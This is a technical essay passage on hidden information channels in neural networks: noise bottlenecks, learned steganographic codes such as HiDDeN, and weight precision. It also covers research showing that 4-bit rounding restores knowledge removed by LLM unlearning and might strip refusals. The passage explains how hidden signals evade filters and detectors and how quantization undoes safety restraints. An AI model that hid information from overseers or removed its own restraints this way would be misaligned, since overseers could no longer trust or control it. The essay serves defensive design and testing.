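To measure the effect, they trained a separate network to find nuclei, using the generated images and restored masks, then tested it on real images. If hidden information makes a nucleus appear in the mask but not in the image, that network learns from false labels. The table gives averages over three runs on the more varied of their two datasets, using a moderately strict definition of a correct match. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of nuclei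 found).

| Method | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 74.3 ± 5% | 68.6 ± 4% |
| Frequency filter | 94.0 ± 1% | 74.0 ± 1% |
| Denoiser | 92.3 ± 1% | 74.7 ± 2% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.0 ± 14% | 50.3 ± 37% |

With the denoiser, the restored mask in the sample images still contained nuclei that the image lacked, so some hidden information remained. The filter and the noise both appeared to remove it. Results varied most by far with noise, and Utz and colleagues suspect that the noise made training unstable. Its F1 score of 50.3 ± 37% would fit two runs near 72% and one near 8%, so noise may have worked about as well as the other methods when training succeeded.

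Noise limits the channel's capacity in a way that filtering and denoising do not. Filtering and denoising are deterministic, so a sender can use any pattern that passes through them, however faint. Because they are also differentiable, backpropagation can train the sender to produce such patterns. For example, a filter that removes fine texture still passes a message encoded in broad, faint variations of brightness. Comparing masks with images would reveal hidden nuclei but could miss other hidden information.

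*StegoGAN* (2024) keeps the hidden signal and uses it to stop an image translator from adding objects that have no counterpart in the source image. This may be a good solution when the goal is a more accurate picture, but it doesn't help when the receiver must not get the hidden information.

### Codes that survive noise

The simplest way to get a message through noise is to repeat it. Suppose a sender raises 100 pixels by one grey level to send a 1 and lowers them by one to send a 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of three levels. A receiver can hardly learn anything from one pixel, but averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.3 levels, so the receiver gets the bit wrong only about 0.04% of the time. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels can carry 1,966 bits this way. Image networks often average neighbouring pixels, so this code should not be hard for them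 to learn.

Noise can change the form of a learned code, as Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to solve puzzles by sending each other messages. In the finished system each message was a single bit, but during training the agents exchanged real numbers so that gradients could pass from receiver to sender. The system added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each number and then applied a sigmoid function.

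The agents sent values clustered around the middle of the range when there was no noise, but adding noise split the values into two groups, one for each meaning. Foerster and colleagues estimate that with noise above 2, agents can reliably distinguish only two values, so the channel carries one bit. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) used weaker noise of 0.5 for the same purpose.

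A designer should expect to need more noise when the blocked information would help the receiver a lot. In one task, the agents had to tell each other which of ten digits they had seen, which takes four bits. Without noise, they never settled on a clean binary code. Noise of 0.5 was enough to produce one when they could exchange four one-bit messages. When they could exchange only one, they still packed more than a bit into it during training, and their performance fell to about 70% of its training level once the system reduced each message to a true bit.

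In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder to hide 30 bits in a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels and a decoder to recover them. To make the hidden messages robust, they damaged the image in a layer between the two. A third network tried to detect altered images, which pushed the encoder to keep its changes inconspicuous.

When the system was trained without damage, its decoder got only 50% of the bits right after JPEG compression, which is no better than guessing. When it was trained with an imitation of JPEG, the decoder recovered 85% of the bits after real JPEG compression. Training required an imitation because the rounding inside JPEG has no useful gradient, but the imitation didn't have to be exact. Other versions withstood blurring, cropping, and having many altered pixels replaced by the originals. In most cases, one system trained on all these kinds of damage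 did nearly as well as systems trained on only one.

The more robust codes also changed the image more. Judging by the published distortion figures, the encoder changed brightness by about 1.5 grey levels (root mean square) when trained without simulated damage, and by about 8 when trained with simulated JPEG compression. The discriminator and a penalty on visible changes limited this increase but did not prevent it.

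HiDDeN also shows that a detector for one trained system may fail on another. A statistical detector with access to the encoder's weights recognised altered images 98% of the time. With access only to five other encoders, trained in the same way from different random starts, it did no better than chance. A designer who retrains a system after adding noise should therefore not rely on a detector built for the old code.

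"Gaussian" in HiDDeN means a blur, not added noise, but later systems of this kind can withstand noise too. *Image Data Hiding in Neural Compressed Latent Representations* (2023) reports a network that is trained with Gaussian noise and withstands it better than HiDDeN does.

Learned radio codes are the closest match to a noisy bottleneck, because engineers train the sender and receiver together with noise between them. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) describes the usual design: an encoder network, a step that limits signal power, a layer that adds Gaussian noise, and a decoder network.

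*An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* (2017) compared such a system with the Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The network learned to send four bits in seven numbers, without any coding theory built in, and made as few errors as the Hamming code with the best possible decoder. *Data-Rate Driven Transmission Strategy for Deep Learning Based Communication Systems* (2018) reports a network that did better than this code. These results show that ordinary training can produce efficient error correction when the loss rewards it. They don't show that a network could find the long codes needed to use all the capacity of an image, because the messages tested had only 16 possible values.

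### How much noise a guarantee needs

Since training can find codes that survive noise, a designer who wants a guarantee has to start from the capacity. Take a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values. If the hidden signal has an amplitude of one grey level and the noise has a standard deviation of σ levels, the limit is

C = 98,304 × log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits.

With noise of three levels, the limit is about 15,000 bits. For strong noise, the formula is close to

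C = 0.72 n × (A/σ)²,

where n is the number of values and A the amplitude of the hidden signal. Doubling the noise therefore reduces the limit to a quarter. Holding it to 100 bits takes noise of about 38 levels.

The table shows how much the limit depends on the assumed strength of the hidden signal. In the last column, the sender can use the whole brightness range, so the limit covers visible and hidden content together.

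| Noise, in grey levels | Hidden signal of 1 level | Hidden signal of 3 levels | Whole brightness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,900 bits | 98,300 bits | 1.06 million bits |
| 8 | 2,200 bits | 18,700 bits | 786,000 bits |
| 38 | 98 bits | 880 bits | 355,000 bits |

Only the last column is easy to enforce, by clipping every value to the allowed range before adding noise. To enforce a limit of one level, the designer must know how the map would have looked without the hidden signal. If the sender draws the map itself, the designer usually has no such reference. A penalty on visible changes encourages a weak signal but doesn't guarantee one.

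Even a 100-bit leak may be far too large, since 10 bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 speakers. Noise is almost useless for blocking a single yes-or-no secret in an image this large, because the sender can repeat it in all 196,608 values. If each value changes by one level, keeping the receiver's accuracy down to 60% takes noise of about 1,750 levels, nearly seven times the full brightness range.

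A smaller bottleneck requires less noise. At 64 × 64 pixels, with the hidden change to each value still limited to one level, noise of 9.4 levels is enough to meet the 100-bit limit.

Filtering out fine detail at the original image size helps much less. With noise of three levels, removing half of the frequencies lowers the limit only from 14,900 to 14,200 bits, because the sender can put the power it would have used for fine patterns into coarser ones, making them stronger relative to the noise.

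### Conditions for the guarantee

The capacity limit depends on several conditions that are easy to break by accident.

The signal power must have a fixed limit, because otherwise the sender can multiply all its values by 100 and the noise no longer matters. Clipping or normalising the values before adding the noise prevents this. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt instead set the noise in proportion to the strength of each image's scores.

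Foerster and colleagues added the noise before using a sigmoid to squeeze the values into a fixed range. This order produces clean binary messages but doesn't guarantee a one-bit limit, because a sender can space its values far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite the noise. Float32 stores very small numbers precisely, so it can represent the sigmoid's output for inputs from about −87 to 17. With values 12 apart, or six standard deviations of the noise, about nine distinguishable messages fit in that range instead of two. A network would need enormous gain to read them, and the finished system avoided the problem by reducing each message to one bit.

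**The noise must be unpredictable and drawn anew for each input.** If the program reuses one noise pattern for every input, the receiver can learn to subtract it as a constant. The receiver can also subtract the noise if it can reproduce the random numbers, for example from a known seed. A sender that knows the noise in advance can compensate for it before sending.

Even fresh noise gives less protection if the same message passes through more than once. A receiver that gets ten copies can average them, which cuts the noise power to a tenth and, when the noise is strong, raises the limit almost tenfold. The designer has to count all the passes together, including repeated requests to a finished system.

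**The noise must stay on after training.** Bashkirova and colleagues used noise to shape what the network learned. If the finished system runs without it, the capacity formula no longer applies, and someone could train a new receiver on the clean output. Software often switches random layers off automatically when a network goes from training to use. PyTorch does this with dropout, and programmers often write noise layers the same way.

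**All information must pass through the noise.** A skip connection or a second copy of the bottleneck can carry noise-free values around it, just as unrounded values can bypass rounding. If the program sets the noise level in proportion to each input and the receiver can read that level exactly, the level can also leak information, as the scale factor of a rounded block can.

**The noise must not be lost to rounding.** In bfloat16, adding noise of 0.0001 to 0.75 almost never changes the stored value, because the nearest other values are about 0.004 away, so a message in the last bit would remain intact. Either the noise must be large compared with the spacing at the largest value the bottleneck can hold, or the program must add it in a more precise format and pass the result on without rounding away the change.

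## Information in the low-order bits of the weights

The weights carry information from training to every later use of the finished model, while a message in a bottleneck exists only while the network runs. Rounding the weights doesn't limit the bottleneck channel, because the activations can still pass from sender to receiver at full precision. Eight billion bfloat16 weights have enough distinct states to hold nearly 128 billion bits. The evidence suggests that networks store little information in the lowest-order bits of their weights, but some of what a model learns late in training depends on differences small enough for coarse rounding to remove.

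### Training with 29 of 32 bits left random

Ivan (2022), in *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights*, left 29 of the 32 bits in every weight at random values and trained only the other three. The network, an image classifier called ResNet-18, still did about as well on CIFAR-10 as after ordinary training. It would be easy to conclude that 29 of the 32 bits in a float32 weight are useless, but the weights in this experiment were not float32 numbers. Each was an integer with a sign bit and 31 magnitude bits, multiplied by a scale that was fixed for the whole layer:

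θ = ± 2^α × (a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ + … + 2³⁰a₃₀).

Here each a is 0 or 1. The trained bits were the sign and the two highest magnitude bits. If the scale makes the largest possible weight about 1, those two bits determine which quarter of the range from 0 to 1 contains the weight's magnitude. The 29 random bits only determine where it falls within that quarter.

In float32, by contrast, the last 29 bits include six of the eight exponent bits, and randomising those six could change a weight by a factor of up to 2⁶³. For a weight above ½, Ivan's three trained bits correspond to the sign, the exponent and the first stored digit of the significand. The experiment therefore shows that the later digits of the significand can be random, but doesn't show that the exponent can be.

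It also doesn't show where ordinary training stores information. The random bits were fixed from the start, so training could adjust the upper three to suit them. When Ivan trained more than 17 of the 32 bits, accuracy was only about 88%, and it rose to the ordinary level as the number of trained bits fell to three. Ivan concludes that the low-order bits work best untrained, as a source of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

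Training more bits may have hurt because of the training method, not because low-order bits are harmful. Ivan used a straight-through estimator, which gives each bit a gradient proportional to its place value. Adam's rescaling then cancels most of the difference between bits, so it pushes many bits of the same weight up or down together. Weights trained this way should tend to end up at zero or at the largest possible value, and Ivan reports this pattern in a smaller network.

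The task also created little need for the low-order bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so its labels contain at most about 166,000 bits. At three bits per weight, ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights can hold about 33 million bits, 200 times as many.

A second experiment tested weights from ordinary float32 training. Ivan divided each layer's weights by the smallest nonzero one, rounded them to integers and changed the lowest bits. In two small image classifiers, the lowest six bits could take any value with no significant effect on accuracy. In the first layer of LeNet, one of the two, such a change is at most about 0.02% of the largest weight. This is good evidence that those networks didn't need these bits to classify images. Someone could therefore hide data in them without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

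### Memorised bits at two precisions

Giving a model more data than it can memorise is a better test of how much its weights can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* did this with sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, none of which a model can predict from general patterns. The researchers measured memorisation as the data's information content minus the length of the shortest code that the trained model's predictions allow. As they added data, this figure rose until the model could memorise no more.

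The largest model in the comparison had 6.86 million parameters (numbers that training adjusts, usually weights). It memorised 25.1 million bits when trained in bfloat16, about as much information as 36,000 complete sequences contain, and 27.1 million when trained in float32. Across the 16 model sizes, float32 increased capacity by an average of about 0.3 bits per parameter. Capacity rose at every size, by between 0.04 and 0.64 bits per parameter, so the gain is probably real, but it is small compared with the 16 extra bits that float32 uses for each parameter.

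Even this gain may come from training finding better values for the upper digits, rather than from information stored in the extra digits. In bfloat16, adding an update smaller than about 0.00006 to a weight of 0.02 has no effect because the sum rounds back to the old value, whereas float32 keeps such updates.

Other estimates differ from the bfloat16 average of about 3.5 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on its own small Transformers and got about 0.8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts instead of random tokens. The true maximum could be higher, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. Still, all these estimates are far below the 16 bits a bfloat16 weight occupies.

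These results don't show which digits of a weight hold the information. A model could spread 3.5 bits of information across all 16 digits, or store a particular piece of knowledge entirely in small differences in the weights. Rounding the weights of a trained model tests this directly.

### How 4-bit rounding undoes unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is extra training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or copyrighted books. Retraining from scratch without the data would be more reliable but is usually too expensive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits brings back much of what it seemed to have forgotten (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 2024).

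In one experiment, they tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter novels. The training reduced the probability the model gave to the novels' text and penalised changes to its predictions on related material from a fan encyclopedia, which it was supposed to remember. The scores in the table measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100. The first column shows scores for continuing passages from the novels word for word, the second for answering questions about the novels, and the third for answering questions about the material to be remembered.

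| Model | Passages | Questions to forget | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Rounding to 8 bits left the unlearning intact, but after rounding to 4 bits, the unlearned model scored close to the original model rounded the same way. Their scores differed by about ten points on the passages and by little on the questions. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the unlearning methods that also protect other knowledge, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Two more advanced rounding methods, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, gave similar results on a set of news articles.

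The percentages depend on whether the comparison is with the rounded or the unrounded original. For the case in the table, Zhang and colleagues give a rise from 13% to 89%, and the 89% matches a comparison with the rounded original (75.6 out of 85.3). *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles. The 54% matches the same kind of passage score compared with the unrounded original. Against the rounded original, it would be about 92%.

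Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the rounding step. For a group of weights whose largest magnitude is M, rounding to N bits uses steps of

Δ = M / 2^(N−1).

Unlearning usually uses a very low learning rate to protect the model's other abilities, so it changes each weight only slightly. If a weight's old and new values round to the same grid point, rounding erases the change.

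Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.2, the weights are spread evenly between grid points, and unlearning moves each weight by 0.0005. The 4-bit step is 0.025, so only about one weight in 50 crosses a rounding boundary. The 8-bit step is 0.0016, so about one in three does. The paper's claim that a change must exceed a full step to survive is slightly too strict, because a smaller change can move a weight across a nearby boundary, and the rounded value then changes by a full step. Rounding therefore leaves a sparse and noisy copy of the update, which may be why the 4-bit model in the table still repeats slightly less than the rounded original.

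Wang and colleagues put the blame on *curvature*, meaning how quickly the loss changes as the weights move away from their current values. If rounding changes the weights by δW, the loss becomes approximately

L(W) + gᵀδW + ½ δWᵀH δW,

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). They found that the loss on the data to be forgotten curved much more sharply around an unlearned model than the loss on the data to be kept. A disturbance of a given size would then damage the forgetting more than the useful knowledge.

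Both explanations can be true. The first fits the table better, because curvature alone doesn't predict that the disturbed model will end up so close to the rounded original on all three scores. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error would help separate the two explanations. If curvature is the main cause, the noise should bring back the forgotten text about as well as rounding does.

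Several methods help unlearning survive rounding to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but changed only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. On the novels, this reduced the 4-bit passage score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on questions the model should still answer fell from 51.3 to 35.5. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues froze the original weights and trained two narrow matrices whose product they added to each weight matrix before rounding. This restriction allowed much higher learning rates, and therefore larger changes to the weights. In the best case, the 4-bit score on questions the model should still answer was 58.1, compared with 50.2 for ordinary unlearning with the same objective.

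Wang and colleagues rounded the most sensitive rows of the weight matrices during training, when computing the loss on the data to be forgotten, and updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With one unlearning objective on the news articles, the 4-bit score on questions to forget fell from 50.1 to 28.3, but the score on questions to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8. A network trained with rounding can adapt so that information survives it, as can happen at a bottleneck, but here the designer wants the information to survive.

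*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effect mostly survives rounding the weights to 4 bits. After rounding, the passage score on the novels was 0.9. On the news articles, the score on questions to forget rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a rounded model retrained without those articles. Rounding therefore doesn't always undo unlearning, but it does undo weight changes that are too small.

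### Does longer training push information into finer digits?

Unlearning is an unusual kind of training, so its small updates may say little about the rest of what a model knows. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked at ordinary training. They trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights and measured how much the loss increased. The increase fitted the formula

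δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits left in each weight and C a constant.

With these values, doubling the training data multiplies the damage from rounding by about 1.4, and removing one more bit multiplies it by 5.4. Rounding to 4 bits does nearly 900 times as much damage as rounding to 8. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the models and data, and regard the trends as the real finding.

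The formula implies that extra training can make a model worse after rounding. As training data increases, the full-precision loss falls more and more slowly while δ keeps growing, so beyond some amount of data δ grows faster than the loss falls. Each extra bit raises that amount about 5.4-fold. At 8 bits it is unrealistically large, but for models trained on far more than a thousand tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect noticeable damage at around 5 bits. They suggest that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it.

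These bits are well above the lowest bits of a float32 number. For the largest weights in a group, a 4-bit step is about two million float32 spacings and an 8-bit step about 130,000. In the terms used for bottlenecks, longer training makes a model depend more on small signals. In other runs, which rounded floating-point weights during training, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of exponent bits and the number of significand bits separately. The first few bits of each reduced the loss a lot, and further bits helped less and less.

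In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the damage from rounding depends mainly on the learning rate, which engineers normally lower towards the end of training, rather than on the amount of data. They rounded saved copies of several open models from different stages of training. For SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed fairly constant for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the rate fell.

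In large projects, the learning rate often falls at the same time as other changes, such as a switch to better data, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own models. A model with 160 million parameters suffered about the same damage whether they lowered the rate after about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two schedules. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, they reproduced the original result. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly with more training data in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model.

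Kumar and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their test on a 30-million-parameter model with a linear decline in the learning rate instead of a cosine one. The damage still grew with data, but both schedules lower the rate for most of the run, so this check can't separate the effect of a falling rate from that of more data. The newer experiments don't rule out an effect of data either, since the damage still grew in the 70-million-parameter model and rose slightly even while the rate was constant.

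The learning rate plausibly affects which digits of its weights a network can use. At a high rate, each training step shifts the weights by a large and partly random amount, which overwrites finer information, much as noise does in a bottleneck. When the rate falls, the weights can settle on more exact values, and the network can come to depend on them. In related work, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that curvature rose sharply as the rate fell, and they think the model moves into a region where small changes to the weights do more harm.

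They also averaged weights saved during training at a constant learning rate. At full precision, the averaged model was worse than models trained with a falling rate, but after 3-bit rounding it was better than all of them. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) supports the link with curvature in a small language model, OPT-125M. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the Hessian trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Lower is better for both.

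| Method | Perplexity at full precision | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 35.58 | 1,605 |
| Falling rate, to 1% of its peak | 31.31 | 1,859 |
| Falling rate, to zero | 31.38 | 1,859 |
| Weight averaging | 31.79 | 1,385 |

Averaging the weights gave nearly the same predictions as lowering the learning rate during training, with about a quarter less curvature. So a model can predict text well without being so sensitive to small changes in its weights.

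As of late 2026, the evidence that the schedule matters is strong, but the separate effect of data is unsettled. Both sides think curvature is a likely cause of the damage but disagree mainly about what increases it. A single formula is unlikely to settle the matter. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 rounded configurations from five model families and found that, at the same number of bits, some kept nearly all their performance while others lost much of it, depending on the model's size, the rounding method and the task.

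### Testing the rounded model

An engineer therefore can't predict what a particular model will lose from the number of bits or the length of training. In the Harry Potter experiment, rounding removed much more of the restraint added by unlearning than of the memory itself. The original model's passage score fell only from 99.8 to 85.3, while the unlearned model's rose from 13.0 to 75.6. Rounding could also remove other restraints that developers add late in training, such as refusals of dangerous requests, if the training changes the weights only slightly, but the unlearning experiments don't test refusals. Later training doesn't always make a model more fragile. In SmolLM3, the damage from 3-bit rounding fell during the fine-tuning stages that teach a model to follow instructions and match human preferences.

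Ordinary quality tests can miss this problem, and their scores can even improve. In the same experiment, rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its score from 33.7 to 51.3 on questions about knowledge it was meant to keep. An engineer who tested only that knowledge would have approved the rounded model, although it could again recite the novels.

Anyone who rounds a model should repeat the original tests for blocked information on the exact version they will deploy, with the rounded original model as a control. If the rounded restrained model behaves almost like the control, rounding has probably erased the restraint. Other people can round released weights without the training data or special prompts, so developers should test the common 4-bit and 8-bit versions before releasing the weights.
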